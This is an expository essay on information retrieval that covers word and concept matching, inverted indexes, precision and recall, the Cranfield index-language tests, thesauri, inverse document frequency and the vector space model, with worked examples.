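# Word matching, concept matching and intended meaning, from information retrieval to the specification of AI behaviour

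## What a search system compares when it matches a query

Information retrieval is the task of finding, in a large collection, the documents that will be useful to a particular person. Web search engines, library catalogues and the search box in a mail program all do it. The person starts with an information need, something they want to find out or get done, whether or not they could put it into words. They give the system a query, usually a few words. The system compares the query with an index, a representation of the documents that it built beforehand. It then scores each document and returns a list with the highest scores at the top. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the same arrangement for older systems and for those built on neural networks. The systems differ in how they represent the query and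 the documents, and in how they score the match.

A searcher would like the system to compare their need with what the documents contain. Lewis and Sparck Jones (1996) point out in *Natural language processing for information retrieval* that the computer has direct access to neither. It compares the query, which stands in for the need, with an index of the documents' content. The simplest comparison is word matching, which scores a document by the query words it contains. Concept matching scores a document using a representation meant to be the same for different wordings of one idea.

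### One search, from need to ranked list

Lewis and Sparck Jones imagine someone who wants to read about cheap production methods for simple prefabricated housing. J. Kirk's "Reed mat huts of Madagascar: design and construction" may well be useful to this person, but its title shares no words with that description. A human reader can work out that a hut is housing, that reed is cheap, and that builders can weave the mats before construction starts. A program that only compares words cannot, because the title doesn't state any of this.

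A collection of three one-line documents shows what such a program does have. The first is Kirk's title, and the other two are made up.

1. Reed mat huts of Madagascar: design and construction
2. Prefabricated housing for cold climates
3. Cheap production methods for pump housing

The program turns these into an inverted index, which *Basic Techniques* (2010), a chapter of an MIT Press textbook on search engines, places at the centre of virtually every retrieval system. A document leads from its number to its words. An inverted index leads from each word to the documents that contain it, much like the index at the back of a book. *A first take at building an inverted index*, from a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, gives the steps. The program collects the documents, cuts each into separate words and normalises them, so that "Friends" becomes "friend". It then sorts the pairs of word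 and document number alphabetically and merges the repeats. The result is a dictionary of terms, each with a postings list, the list of documents where the term occurs. For the three titles, without "of", "and" and "for" and with plurals reduced to singulars, it looks like this:

| Term | Number of documents | Postings list |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1 | 3 |
| climate | 1 | 2 |
| cold | 1 | 2 |
| construction | 1 | 1 |
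| design | 1 | 1 |
| housing | 2 | 2, 3 |
| hut | 1 | 1 |
| madagascar | 1 | 1 |
| mat | 1 | 1 |
| method | 1 | 3 |
| prefabricated | 1 | 2 |
| production | 1 | 3 |
| pump | 1 | 3 |
| reed | 1 | 1 |

The searcher types the query "cheap production methods for simple prefabricated housing". The program looks up six terms. "Simple" has no entry. "Cheap", "production" and "method" lead to document 3, "prefabricated" leads to document 2, and "housing" leads to both. Each document gets one point for each query term it contains, so document 3 scores four, document 2 scores two and document 1 scores zero. The program lists document 3, about the pump, first and document 2, about cold climates, second. It does not list document 1, the Madagascar paper.

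Working systems also give rare words more weight and often allow for document length. But a document that contains none of the query's terms still scores zero, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the system can ignore it. Indexing the full text of Kirk's paper might help if the body contained the word "housing" or "cheap". That would be luck, though, and Lewis and Sparck Jones remark that authors always leave much unsaid about their subject.

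The bad ranking has two causes, and both have names. Synonymy is the use of different words for the same thing. Suppose the searcher had typed "factory-made homes". The dictionary has no entry for "factory", "made" or "home", so the list comes back empty, although document 2 is about exactly that. (A hut is strictly a kind of housing and not another word for it, but discussions of retrieval often let synonymy cover such near relations as well.)

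Polysemy is the reverse case, in which one word has several meanings. In document 3, "housing" means the casing of a pump, and the match on that word helped to put the document on top. A search for just "cheap housing" would also rank it first, because it matches both words and the document about buildings matches only one.

Teufel's *Lecture 5*, from a Cambridge course on information retrieval, gives a more elaborate example. Someone wants to know whether red wine reduces the risk of a heart attack more than white wine does, and types "red wine white wine heart attack". The collection contains a report of a speech that was at its heart an attack on the wine lobby for downplaying the role of red and white wine in drunk driving. The report contains every word of the query but has nothing about heart disease.

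Polysemy usually causes fewer problems in longer queries. Lewis and Sparck Jones observe that when a document and a request share several words, each word probably has the same sense in both, so matching them together resolves much of the ambiguity. Teufel's sentence is a deliberate exception. A one-word query has no other words to help identify the intended sense.

### Relevance, recall and precision

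The report of the speech is a bad result because it doesn't meet the information need, even though it is an excellent match for the query. In information retrieval, a document is usually considered relevant if it meets the need. *Information retrieval system evaluation*, from the same Cambridge textbook, notes that people often misunderstand this in practice because the need, unlike the query, isn't visible. Anyone who wants to test a system therefore has to write the need down.

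The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, spells out in detail what counts as relevant to a query. Teufel gives the example of a topic titled "hair loss is a symptom of what diseases". Assessors, who judge which documents are relevant, are told that the loss must be of head hair in humans, that "thinning hair" counts, and that hair loss from drug therapy does not. Even with such notes, assessors disagree. Teufel gives figures for five TREC topics, including one where they disagreed on 6 of 211 documents and another where they disagreed on 157 of 400. She thinks this disagreement has a large effect on a system's absolute score but almost none on which of two systems scores higher.

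Once there are judgments, two fractions describe a result list:

- precision = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all documents retrieved
- recall = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

Suppose the searcher in the housing example would accept documents 1 and 2, and the system retrieved documents 3 and 2. Document 3, the one on the pump, isn't relevant, so one of the two retrieved documents is relevant and precision is 1/2. The system missed document 1, the Madagascar paper, so it found one of the two relevant documents and recall is also 1/2.

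For a ranked list, both values depend on how far down the searcher reads. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a system ranks a collection of 25 documents, and the 9 relevant ones appear at positions 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 18 and 25.

| Documents read | Relevant so far | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 11% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 22% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 56% |
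| 15 | 7 | 47% | 78% |
| 25 | 9 | 36% | 100% |

Recall can only stay level or rise as the searcher reads down the list, while precision tends to fall. To get a single number, testers often average the precision at each position where a relevant document appears. This average precision is about 0.6 for the list above, and its mean over many queries is a common score for comparing systems. Accuracy, the share of all documents that a system classifies correctly, would be useless here. *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, also from the Cambridge textbook, explains that normally over 99.9% of a collection is irrelevant to a given need, so a system could score nearly perfectly by returning nothing.

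Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the searcher. Most people searching the web want a good first page of results and do not care what else exists. A paralegal, or someone checking whether a patent already covers an invention, will read many irrelevant documents to avoid missing a relevant one. Serving both kinds of searcher is hard because changes to an index that raise precision usually lower recall, and vice versa. Lewis and Sparck Jones put typical results in 1996 at 30 to 60% for either measure, based on tests with collections of at most 30,000 documents.

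A searcher can estimate precision by reading down the list, but cannot estimate recall that way. The person who wanted cheap housing cannot tell from the list that the Madagascar paper exists. Testers have a milder form of the same problem. TREC's collections are too large for anyone to judge every document against every need, so in the main TREC test the assessors judged only documents that at least one competing system had ranked near the top. The count therefore leaves out any relevant document that no system ranked near the top, and documents that use synonyms of the query's words are the most likely to be left out.

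### Three gaps between the need and the match

A query may lead to the wrong documents because of synonymy, because it leaves out part of what the searcher means, or because the searcher does not yet know what they need. A remedy for one of these problems may do little for the others.

When a searcher and a writer use different words for one idea, the problem is usually called vocabulary mismatch. Experimenters in the 1980s measured its extent. Lewis and Sparck Jones attribute it to differences in language and in perspective. "Prefabricated" and "unit construction" are different expressions for the same notion, while "prefabricated" and "factory made" reflect different views of how the work is done. In either case, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, the searcher has to guess the words that the writer used.

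Concept matching addresses this gap. One method uses a table that groups words into classes. In an example from Lewis and Sparck Jones, the table replaces "house", "apartment" and "hut" with the single term DWELLING. If the class also includes "housing", and the system applies the table to both queries and documents, Kirk's paper gets its first point. Jurafsky and Martin recommend another method, the embedding, which is a list of numbers that a trained model produces for a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, whatever their wording.

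Both methods have drawbacks. A system that has merged "apartment" and "hut" can't distinguish them, so someone looking for an apartment may also get results about huts. An index has to treat different wordings as equal while keeping different subjects separate, and Lewis and Sparck Jones describe these demands as conflicting. To reduce the conflict, they suggest keeping the documents' original words in the index and applying the table only at search time, as a suggestion that the system can adjust for each query.

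A query can leave out part of what the searcher means. "Cheap" may mean economical to produce or poor in quality, and the person typing it may not notice the ambiguity. Someone who types "housing" may mean temporary housing but not think to add the detail. The problem is worst with the shortest queries. *Information retrieval system evaluation* gives the example of "python", which one person types to buy a snake and another to learn a programming language. Each knows which they want and could easily sort the results.

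Concept matching helps with an ambiguous word to the extent that the rest of the query settles its meaning. A good embedding should place "python cage size" near pages about reptiles. Given only "python", the system has no basis for a choice and can only favour the more common meaning or return a mixture. Missing conditions are harder still. The title of the hair-loss topic does not exclude drug therapy, and a page on hair loss from medication is close to that title in both words and meaning. A system that represented the title perfectly would have good reason to return the page, but the assessor would mark it irrelevant. The system has to get the missing condition from another source, such as a question put to the searcher or a record of their earlier searches.

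Searchers often have no definite need to express, unlike the searcher in the red-wine example, who has one but expresses it badly. Lewis and Sparck Jones describe document retrieval as a service for people who are ignorant of a subject and want to learn about it by reading, and they attribute vague and incomplete requests to this ignorance. *Information interaction*, a paper on the theory of retrieval, takes up a well-known division of needs into verificative, conscious topical and muddled. Roughly, a person with a verificative need wants to check or recover something they already know of, one with a conscious topical need wants to learn more about a subject they can name, and one with a muddled need wants to explore something they cannot yet describe. Needs also change during a search. *Models of Information Seeking* reports observational studies in which people learned about the topic as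 they scanned the results and formed new questions as they answered old ones.

Better matching of the first query gives such a person some help. It can bring up Kirk's paper, which may supply terms or ideas for a second attempt. Relevance feedback helps a little more. The searcher marks a document as useful, and the system adds some of its prominent words, such as "unit" and "construct", to the query. Lewis and Sparck Jones caution that this still needs a sensible starting point, which a person with a muddled need may be unable to give.

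The standard tests provide little evidence about this gap. NIST slides on criticisms of the tests list several assumptions behind them, including that similarity of topic can stand in for relevance and that the user's need does not change. Critics object that a fixed set of judgments cannot reflect a changing need. NIST answers that the tests exist to compare systems, and a fixed need is convenient for that purpose. But a higher score is evidence about how well a system serves searchers whose needs could be written down in advance.

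## Concept languages built by hand and the Cranfield tests, 1945 to 1967

The table that replaces "house", "apartment" and "hut" with DWELLING comes out of work that began at the end of the Second World War. In 1946 large numbers of wartime technical reports were declassified, and librarians had to make their contents findable. Cleverdon (1991), in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, recalls that European libraries tended to use a classification, which gives every subject a place in one scheme, while American libraries used alphabetical subject headings. Some critics of both systems wanted an index of ideas that would be the same whatever words an author had used, while Mortimer Taube, an American government librarian, wanted to index by single words. Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of a small aeronautics college at Cranfield in England, spent more than a decade testing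 the rival claims.

### Proposals for an index of ideas

Joyce and Needham's *The Thesaurus Approach to Information Retrieval* (1957) traces the literature on mechanised retrieval back to a 1945 article by Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war. Bush thought that researchers neglected existing work because library classification served them badly. He imagined a machine, the Memex, that would hold a researcher's own library on microfilm and produce every relevant reference at once. The owner would build associative trails by joining pairs of items, so that either would later bring up the other.

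The items on a trail need not share any words, because a person links them. But a trail leads only to items that someone has already linked, so a search on housing would find Kirk's paper on reed huts only if some reader had already made that connection. Robert Fairthorne, a British writer on retrieval, reviewed Bush's essay in 1948. Robertson (1994), in *Computer Retrieval as Seen Through the Pages of Journal of Documentation*, calls the review affectionate but quite critical.

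Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, wanted a machine to recognise the ideas in documents. His 1957 paper *A Statistical Approach to Mechanized Encoding and Searching of Literary Information* described writing as breaking an idea into smaller ideas until the writer reaches ones the reader already shares, which he called notions. People in one profession have a common stock of notions, which he named "technese", and a chemist's notions would be the same in English and in German. A machine that could identify notions regardless of wording could compare documents by the notions they contain.

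The work would start with a statistical analysis of a collection and a thesaurus-like dictionary of the words that express each notion in that field. A machine would use the dictionary to turn each document into a pattern of notions, then look for documents whose patterns resembled that of the question. Luhn reasoned that the more closely two patterns agreed, the more likely the texts were to hold similar information. He relied on nearness to indicate how notions in a text were related, because someone would have to work out the actual relationships afresh for every document. Notions in the same sentence counted as closely related, and notions that shared only a paragraph or a chapter counted as less so.

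James Perry and Allen Kent, at Western Reserve University in Cleveland, wanted to record relations between terms. Their semantic code split a term into more general ideas. "Thermometer", for instance, might become a combination of instrument, measurement and temperature. The indexer then added roles and links. A role gives the part a thing plays, such as raw material or product, and a link joins terms that belong together. Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, mentions a stock example from the arguments of the time, lead coatings on copper pipes. A searcher cannot tell these from copper coatings on lead pipes if the index holds only "lead", "copper", "coating" and "pipe", but can if it also links "lead" to "coating". Perry (1959), in *Exploitation of Abstracts by Applying Machine Translation Techniques*, described how to encode abstracts for electronic searching, and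 claimed that extensive tests in metallurgy had shown the method's practical value.

Joyce and Needham favoured a thesaurus, which groups index terms by meaning and links related ones. According to Dextre Clarke's *Origins and Trajectory of the Long Thesaurus Debate* (2016), some people wanted a thesaurus to control which terms a searcher could use, and others wanted it to expand a search with more terms. The chemical company Du Pont had the first full-scale working thesaurus in 1959.

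### How two people code one subject differently

Luhn had published a simpler scheme in *A New Method of Recording and Searching Information* (1953), in which people do the coding and a machine only compares the results. A recorder codes the documents and an inquirer codes the questions by the same steps. They write down specific terms for the subject, look them up in a dictionary, and replace them with broader "key terms". A specific term can be listed under several key terms if its meaning overlaps them. The machine scans the whole collection for records that contain a set fraction of the question's key terms, say three out of five. The inquirer can begin with a broad search, see how much material exists, and narrow the search step by step.

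The search for cheap production methods for simple prefabricated housing can be repeated with an invented dictionary. The searcher's words lead to five key terms, and two indexers separately code Kirk's paper, "Reed mat huts of Madagascar: design and construction".

| Key term in the question | Searcher's word | First indexer | Second indexer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWELLING | housing | yes, from "hut" | yes, from "hut" |
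| MANUFACTURE | production methods | yes, from "construction" | yes, from "construction" |
| LOW COST | cheap | no | yes, because reed is cheap |
| PREASSEMBLY | prefabricated | no | yes, because builders weave the mats first |
| SIMPLICITY | simple | no | no |

The first indexer works from the title. The dictionary lists "construction" under both BUILDING and MANUFACTURE, so the paper gets both key terms, and MANUFACTURE is one of the five in the question. The second indexer reads the paper and adds LOW COST and PREASSEMBLY. If the searcher asks for three-fifths of the question's key terms, the machine finds the paper under the second coding, which matches four, and misses it under the first, which matches two. Both codings improve on word matching, which gave the paper no points. The searcher could lower the fraction to two-fifths and find the paper under either coding, but that search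 would also return an article on the construction of luxury villas, because it too has DWELLING and MANUFACTURE.

Luhn expected such differences. He drew a diagram in which two people code the same topic, and one matches three of the five ideal criteria while the other matches four. He noted that disagreements grow as the terms become more specific, so he proposed using many broad key terms, even if some were redundant.

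A dictionary of this kind can settle a disagreement about wording, such as "hut" or "house", but it can't supply a key term that the indexer never thought of. Cleverdon later gathered figures on how much competent people agree. Two people who each compile a thesaurus on the same subject may have only 60% of their terms in common. Two people indexing the same document may have only 30% of their terms in common, and two people carrying out the same search may have only 40% of their retrieved documents in common.

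### Taube's single words and a failed comparison

Taube had analysed some 40,000 subject headings in a large card catalogue and found that they were combinations of only about 7,000 different words. He proposed to index by those words, which he called uniterms, and to leave the combining to the searcher. The result is an inverted index on cardboard, with one card for each uniterm. Someone who wants documents on prefabricated housing takes out the cards for "prefabricated" and "housing" and looks for document numbers that appear on both. Other indexes of the period used cards with holes, so that light shone through wherever a document had all the terms. Robertson mentions one at Malvern, in England, where in 1955 the staff used a Black & Decker drill to make the holes in foot-square metal plates.

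A uniterm search can miss documents that use synonyms, and combining uniterms can produce false matches. In an example from *Information Representation and Retrieval*, a search for "computer desk" also returns documents about desk computers. Supporters answered that a uniterm index was cheaper and faster to make.

In 1953 the US Armed Services Technical Information Agency (ASTIA) compared uniterms with its own subject headings. Borlund (2013) gives the figures in *Interactive Information Retrieval*. ASTIA's staff and the staff of Taube's company, Documentation Inc., each indexed the same 15,000 documents and searched them for the same 98 requests. ASTIA's team retrieved 2,220 documents that it considered relevant and Taube's team 1,560, with only 580 in common. The teams disagreed about the relevance of 1,577 documents. They had not agreed on a procedure for settling such disagreements, and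 both had an interest in the outcome. According to Cleverdon, they were still arguing about the meaning of the first question at the end of the second day.

Cleverdon tried to design a test that didn't need anyone's opinion about relevance. In a pilot with a colleague, Bob Thorne, he used 200 papers on aeronautics and 40 questions, each based on one of the papers. A search succeeded if it found that paper, known as the source document.

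### Cranfield 1: four indexes of the same papers

A grant of $28,000 from the US National Science Foundation paid for a test on a much larger scale. Cleverdon's staff indexed 18,000 papers on aeronautical engineering in each of four ways:

- the Universal Decimal Classification, a general library classification
- an alphabetical list of subject headings
- a faceted classification made for the test, in which the indexer builds up a complex subject from elements of different kinds
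- uniterms

Three indexers with different qualifications indexed the papers, under time limits of 2 to 16 minutes a paper. People in 58 organisations supplied 1,200 questions, each based on a single paper in the collection.

All four indexes led searchers to the source document in roughly 74 to 82% of cases. Uniterms did slightly better than the others, and the faceted classification did worst. Spending more than four minutes indexing a paper did not improve the results. Students who repeated the searches did as well as the project's staff, which was evidence against the view that a classification is harder for outsiders to use.

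Cleverdon's *Aslib Cranfield research project* (1962) concentrated on why searches had missed their source documents. Most failures came from human error in indexing, searching or preparing the cards, and he could connect only about one in twenty with the indexing system. Robertson reports that after the analysis of failures, the staff tried a different arrangement of the cards for the faceted classification, and it went from worst of the four systems to best. The result therefore depended partly on details of implementation rather than on the principles that the advocates had been arguing about. According to Sparck Jones in *The Cranfield tests*, F. W. Lancaster and Jack Mills concluded that the indexing system by itself mattered less than people had generally assumed.

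Meanwhile, Cleverdon tested the index of metallurgical literature at Western Reserve. One search of the full 50,000 documents reputedly took a computer eight hours, so the test used only 1,000 documents and 104 questions. This time the testers identified all the documents relevant to each question, which allowed them to measure precision as well as recall. The Western Reserve system did significantly worse than a faceted card catalogue of the same papers. Cleverdon thought its roles and links were so powerful that searchers had trouble using them without eliminating every document. Sparck Jones attributes the failures mainly to poor searching. Both explanations can be right, because a searcher who uses a role has to guess which role the indexer assigned, and each extra label gives them another chance to disagree.

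### Cranfield 2: twenty-nine index languages

Cleverdon ran several systems side by side and became convinced that they were mixtures of the same few devices. Merging synonyms is a recall device because it brings in documents that use another word, and requiring two terms together is a precision device because it excludes documents that contain only one of them. Cranfield 2 was a laboratory test of these devices, singly and in combination.

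For the questions, Cleverdon wrote to about 200 authors of recent research papers. He asked each to state the problem behind the paper as a question, to add other questions that had come up during the work, and to grade the references in the paper for relevance to each question on a scale of 1 to 5. These references made up the collection of 1,400 documents, and the authors' own papers stayed out of it. Six students then spent three months checking the documents against 279 questions. They sent anything that looked relevant to the author of the question, who made the final decision. (Borlund gives the number of questions in the test as 211.)

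An indexer read each document and picked out its concepts, which usually took two or three words to express. The indexer then listed the single words in those concepts, on average 33 per document. Cleverdon, Mills and Keen explain in *Factors Determining the Performance of Indexing Systems* that they started from single terms because they could regroup only these freely. They could merge different forms of a word, then true synonyms, then words that are only sometimes synonyms, and then whole families of related words. This merging reduced 3,150 terms to 310 and gave eight languages based on single words. Another fifteen languages used the concepts as complete phrases, and six used a published thesaurus of engineering terms.

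The clerical staff worked through all 29 languages by hand, on specially prepared sheets, because no computer program of the time could do this. They counted how many terms each document shared with each question. When the terms were single words taken from the documents, requiring one shared word gave 95% recall and 0.9% precision. Requiring four gave about 38% recall and 7.6% precision.

Cleverdon compared whole languages using a version of normalised recall, a single score that rises as the relevant documents move towards the top of a ranked list. The table shows some of the results.

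| Index language | Normalised recall |
|---|---|
| Single words, with word forms merged | 65.82 |
| Single words, with synonyms merged | 65.23 |
| Single words as they stood in the documents | 65.00 |
| Thesaurus terms, best result | 61.76 |
| Single words in the broadest families | 61.17 |
| Concepts as phrases in the documents' own words | 44.64 |

Cleverdon and Keen (1966), in *Factors determining the performance of indexing systems. Volume 2, Test results*, conclude that single words did best, thesaurus terms came in the middle and concepts did worst. However, two concept languages that grouped their phrases scored about 63, above every language based on the thesaurus.

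"Concept" also had a narrower meaning at Cranfield than in Luhn's proposal. A Cranfield concept was a phrase that an indexer had taken from the document, and in the language at the bottom of the table a question had to contain the same phrase to match it. That language therefore depended more on wording than uniterms did. Grouping single words under broader terms is the closer test of Luhn's idea. Luhn had recommended broad key terms to reduce disagreement, but in this test the broadest families lowered the score by almost 4, while merging synonyms raised it by only 0.23.

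Cleverdon and colleagues give an example of how a broad class produces irrelevant matches. If someone puts "upper" in a class of spatial terms that also includes "underwater" and "buried", a question about the upper atmosphere matches documents about things under water or in the ground. In *The Cranfield Tests on Index Language Devices*, Cleverdon (1967) treated specificity, or how narrow the index terms are, as the most important consideration.

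An indexer had chosen which parts of each document the single-word languages represented, so they were not raw text either. Cleverdon got clearly worse results with all the words in the abstracts, about 60 per document, than with the indexer's 33. Titles, with about seven words, also gave worse results. He suspected that full text would do worse still, at least for scientific literature. These searches gave every word the same weight unless the indexer had graded it, and nobody had yet tried weights based on how rare a word is in the collection.

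### Why the result surprised people

Robertson says the good score for ordinary words shocked many people at the time. Library classifications often came with a philosophy of how human knowledge fits together, and their makers wanted to get away from the vagaries of ordinary language. The result suggested that much of this work was unnecessary. Cleverdon himself had begun with the hypothesis that adding devices to single words would inevitably improve the results, and he says nobody had thought it remotely possible that plain words would do so well.

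Cleverdon and Keen point out that few people were defending plain words by then. Taube had done so in 1951, but within a couple of years he was adding maps of associated terms to his own system. Many national and international organisations were compiling thesauri because they believed that only classes of terms could give high recall. In Cranfield 1, the words in titles had been enough for a recall of 97%, which hinted otherwise. But that test did not measure precision, and Cleverdon's team had assumed that a conventional index language would be more precise at the same recall. Cranfield 2 did not support that assumption.

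### Objections to the tests

Don Swanson of the University of Chicago objected that Cranfield 1 used questions based on documents in the collection. In ordinary use there is usually no source document, and he thought the questions were too close to the papers they came from. Others complained that finding one known paper is a poor test of a search and does not measure precision. The method may also have favoured uniterms, if people writing the questions borrowed words from the papers in front of them. Cleverdon replied that the method had been a crude but practical way to avoid the ASTIA dispute, and that nobody had proposed a better one. Cranfield 2 met several objections by leaving out the source documents and judging the relevance of the remaining documents.

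Swanson then argued that the way Cleverdon had obtained these relevance judgements had influenced the new results. Cleverdon complained that this ignored two earlier checks. In *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests*, he had used three new sets of judgements to rank nineteen of the index languages again. The correlation with the original ranking was never below 0.921, where 1 would be an identical order. Gerard Salton, who led a project on computer retrieval at Cornell, had also found that new judgements did not change the comparison. These checks are strong evidence against the charge that the judges' opinions decided the order.

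It is a weaker reply to the worry about borrowed words, because new judgements don't change the wording of the questions. The people who wrote the Cranfield 2 questions had read and cited many of the documents in the collection. They were also specialists in one field, with what Luhn would have called a common technese. Their words probably matched the documents better than a newcomer's would have, which left less room for merging synonyms to help. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well matching plain words would work for someone who asks for "factory-made homes" in a collection that says "prefabricated housing".

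The collection was also small. Cleverdon defended its size by arguing that judging every document against every question mattered more than having many documents, and was practical only with a small collection. People still argued about whether the students had found all the relevant documents. Later work gives some reason for caution about results from a single collection. Robertson recalls that some of Karen Sparck Jones's results with automatically formed groups of words held on the Cranfield documents but failed on others.

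The main findings on hand-built languages held up better. In his early studies with several collections, Salton reported that phrases worked no better than single terms, that synonym dictionaries helped, and that hierarchies helped less than he had expected. Cleverdon and Keen had declined to generalise from a single test, but thought it would be surprising if the results were unique to theirs. Their appendix volume, *Factors determining the performance of indexing systems* (1966), contains full information on the documents and questions so that anyone could repeat the experiment.

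### What survives of the thesaurus

People kept making thesauri despite the test results. In 1967 the Engineers Joint Council published its *Thesaurus of Engineering and Scientific Terms* with an appendix of rules that are still recognisable in the current international standard, ISO 25964. Dextre Clarke estimates that people have produced thousands of thesauri since then.

Luhn had already become doubtful by 1961, when he warned that an artificial language would have little advantage wherever machines could handle ordinary language automatically. He objected mainly that indexers choose key concepts based on past knowledge, and so may hide aspects of a document that become important later. Michael Keen, who had worked on Cranfield 2, went on to test more index languages and in 1973 reported no really large differences between them. Dextre Clarke suspects that cost did more than any of these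 findings to reduce the use of thesauri. A large organisation has to pay people to maintain the vocabulary and index every document with it.

The tests most clearly supported one part of the thesaurus, the merging of synonyms and word forms. The other parts are still used mostly where there is too little text for word statistics to work well. Dextre Clarke's 2016 list of such uses includes in-house collections, bibliographic databases, and collections of music and still images. A photograph of a reed hut, for example, contains no words until a cataloguer adds some. Museums around the world catalogue their holdings with the Getty's *Art & Architecture Thesaurus*, so a searcher can use one term for a type of object whatever each museum calls it.

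## Weighting words by their statistics, 1957 to 1994

Luhn's scheme of 1957 needed a dictionary of notions for each field. A group in Cambridge hoped that a computer could find groups of related words by itself, from counts of how often words occurred in the same documents. They worked on this for about ten years with little success. But the attempt led one of them, Karen Sparck Jones (Spärck Jones in some of her papers), to a simple way of weighting plain words. By 1994 Stephen Robertson and others had built on it to produce BM25, which is still a standard formula for word matching.

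### Word classes made by computer

The Cambridge Language Research Unit, under Margaret Masterman, had used a thesaurus as an intermediary in machine translation, and then saw that a thesaurus could also help match different wordings in retrieval. Sparck Jones (1988), in *A look back and a look forward*, writes that she and Roger Needham wanted to build such a thesaurus automatically. Their programs put words in the same class if they tended to occur in the same documents. A search for one word would then also find documents containing the others in its class, which should raise recall.

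A class of this kind mixes synonyms with words that occur alongside them. An author who writes "prefabricated" may never write "factory-made", so the two words seldom occur in the same document, and the program can connect them only through words that occur with both, such as "panel". The group thought this was acceptable because writers express any one idea in many ways, so a useful class has to be mixed.

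Tests on the Cranfield 2 material began in 1965, and the gains were disappointing. Spärck Jones (2004), in *IDF term weighting and IR research lessons*, explains that words occurring in many documents dominated the classes. If "prefabricated" shares a class with "building", a search for "prefabricated" also matches every document that contains "building", and most of those are irrelevant. Small classes of very similar words did best. She then grouped only the rarer words and left each common word on its own. These classes worked on the Cranfield documents but not on others, and she had great difficulty finding out why.

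Small collections may have been part of the problem. In one Cranfield set of 200 documents, the average word appeared in only nine, which gave little evidence of which words belong together. In 1976 Sparck Jones finished a much larger series of tests, with hundreds of runs on several collections, and concluded that ten years of work had gained nothing from classification.

### Inverse document frequency

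If common words were the problem, a system could leave words ungrouped and give less weight to matches on common ones. Sparck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, arrived at this approach by redefining "specific". Indexers called a term specific if its meaning was narrow, so "cocoa" was more specific than "beverage". She proposed measuring specificity by the number of documents a term occurs in, with fewer documents meaning greater specificity. A word that occurs in most of a collection does little to separate the relevant documents from the rest, however narrow its meaning. In the Cranfield set, "flow" occurred in 144 of the 200 documents.

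Searchers also prefer common words. The average word in the Cranfield requests occurred in 31.6 documents, compared with nine for the vocabulary as a whole. Deleting the most frequent words from requests did not solve this, because many relevant documents shared few other words with them. In a collection of 797 documents on information science, doing so cut the maximum recall from 75% to 25%.

Needham suggested a formula for the weight. For a word that occurs in n of N documents, it is

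weight = f(N) − f(n) + 1

where f(n) is the smallest whole number m for which 2 to the power m is at least n. With 200 documents f(N) is 8, so a word in 90 documents gets a weight of 2 and a word in three documents gets 7. A document that matches on words with frequencies of 15 and 43 scores 5 + 3 = 8. One that matches on words with frequencies of 3 and 7 scores 7 + 6 = 13. Under plain counting both would score two. Later writers smoothed out the steps and called the result inverse document frequency:

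idf = log(N ÷ n)

Weighted words clearly beat unweighted ones on all three of Sparck Jones's collections. The gain was about as large as any achieved on them by other means, including carefully built thesauri, although researchers had reported their results too differently to compare exactly. The largest collection had only 797 documents, and she asked for tests on much bigger ones. But the method needed only a count of the documents containing each word, and the weights adjusted automatically as a collection grew.

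### Why a rare shared word is strong evidence

The 1972 paper relied mostly on intuition. Robertson and Sparck Jones supplied a theory in 1976, and Robertson (2004), in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, shows how it explains the earlier formula. Let p be the probability that a relevant document contains a certain query word, and q the probability that an irrelevant document contains it. The best weight for the word is then

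w = log [ p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)q ]

The quantity in square brackets is the factor by which containing the word multiplies a document's odds of being relevant, compared with an otherwise identical document that lacks it.

Before the searcher has judged any documents, p is unknown, but the system can set it to 1/2. Nearly every document in a collection is irrelevant to any one need, so q, the share of irrelevant documents containing the word, is close to n ÷ N, the share of all documents containing it. Putting these values into the formula gives log[(N − n) ÷ n], which for a rare word is almost the same as idf.

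Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, with "prefabricated" in 10 of them and "housing" in 500. An irrelevant document has about one chance in 1,000 of containing "prefabricated" and one in 20 of containing "housing". On these assumptions, "prefabricated" multiplies the odds of relevance by 999 and "housing" by only 19. A rare word seldom appears in a document by chance, so a match on one is more likely to reflect a shared subject.

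The assumption about p does not account for synonyms. If most authors write "factory-made", far fewer than half of the relevant documents may contain "prefabricated". Suppose only one in ten does. Finding the word still multiplies the odds by 111, which is strong evidence of relevance. But its absence is now very weak evidence against relevance, because nine in ten relevant documents lack it too.

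Fixing p at 1/2 also gives a negative weight to any word that occurs in more than half the documents in the collection, so a document loses points for containing a word the searcher asked for. Robertson and Walker removed this fault by letting p rise with the frequency of the word.

Other writers have tried to derive idf from Claude Shannon's theory of information, where a similar logarithm measures how much information a message carries. Robertson is sceptical because every word in a document would carry information on that view, so there would be no reason to count only the words in the query. The theory based on relevance justifies leaving out the other words because, without other evidence, there is no reason to think they have anything to do with the user's need.

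### Documents as vectors

Sparck Jones worked with lists that recorded only whether a word belonged to a document. Salton's group used abstracts and short texts, where they could also count how often each word occurred. This count is the term frequency, or tf. Salton, Wong and Yang (1975), in *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing*, represent a document as a vector, which is a list of weights with one place for each term in the vocabulary:

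D = (d₁, d₂, …, dₜ)

The query becomes a vector Q = (q₁, q₂, …, qₜ) in the same way. With three terms, each vector is an arrow in ordinary space, and with more terms the geometry works the same way in more dimensions. The system can score a document by the angle between its arrow and the query's, usually through the cosine of that angle:

cos(Q, D) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₜdₜ) ÷ (length of Q × length of D)

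Length here means the length of the arrow, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The cosine is 1 if the query and the document have the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no terms.

Salton and his colleagues weighted each word by tf times idf, so the highest weights went to words that are frequent in the document and rare in the collection. They report that this raised precision by about 14% on average over using tf alone. When they reversed idf to favour words common in the collection, performance fell by about 10%.

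The geometry captures no more about meaning than the word counts do, because each term has its own axis at right angles to all the others. "Hut" is therefore as far from "house" as it is from "pump".

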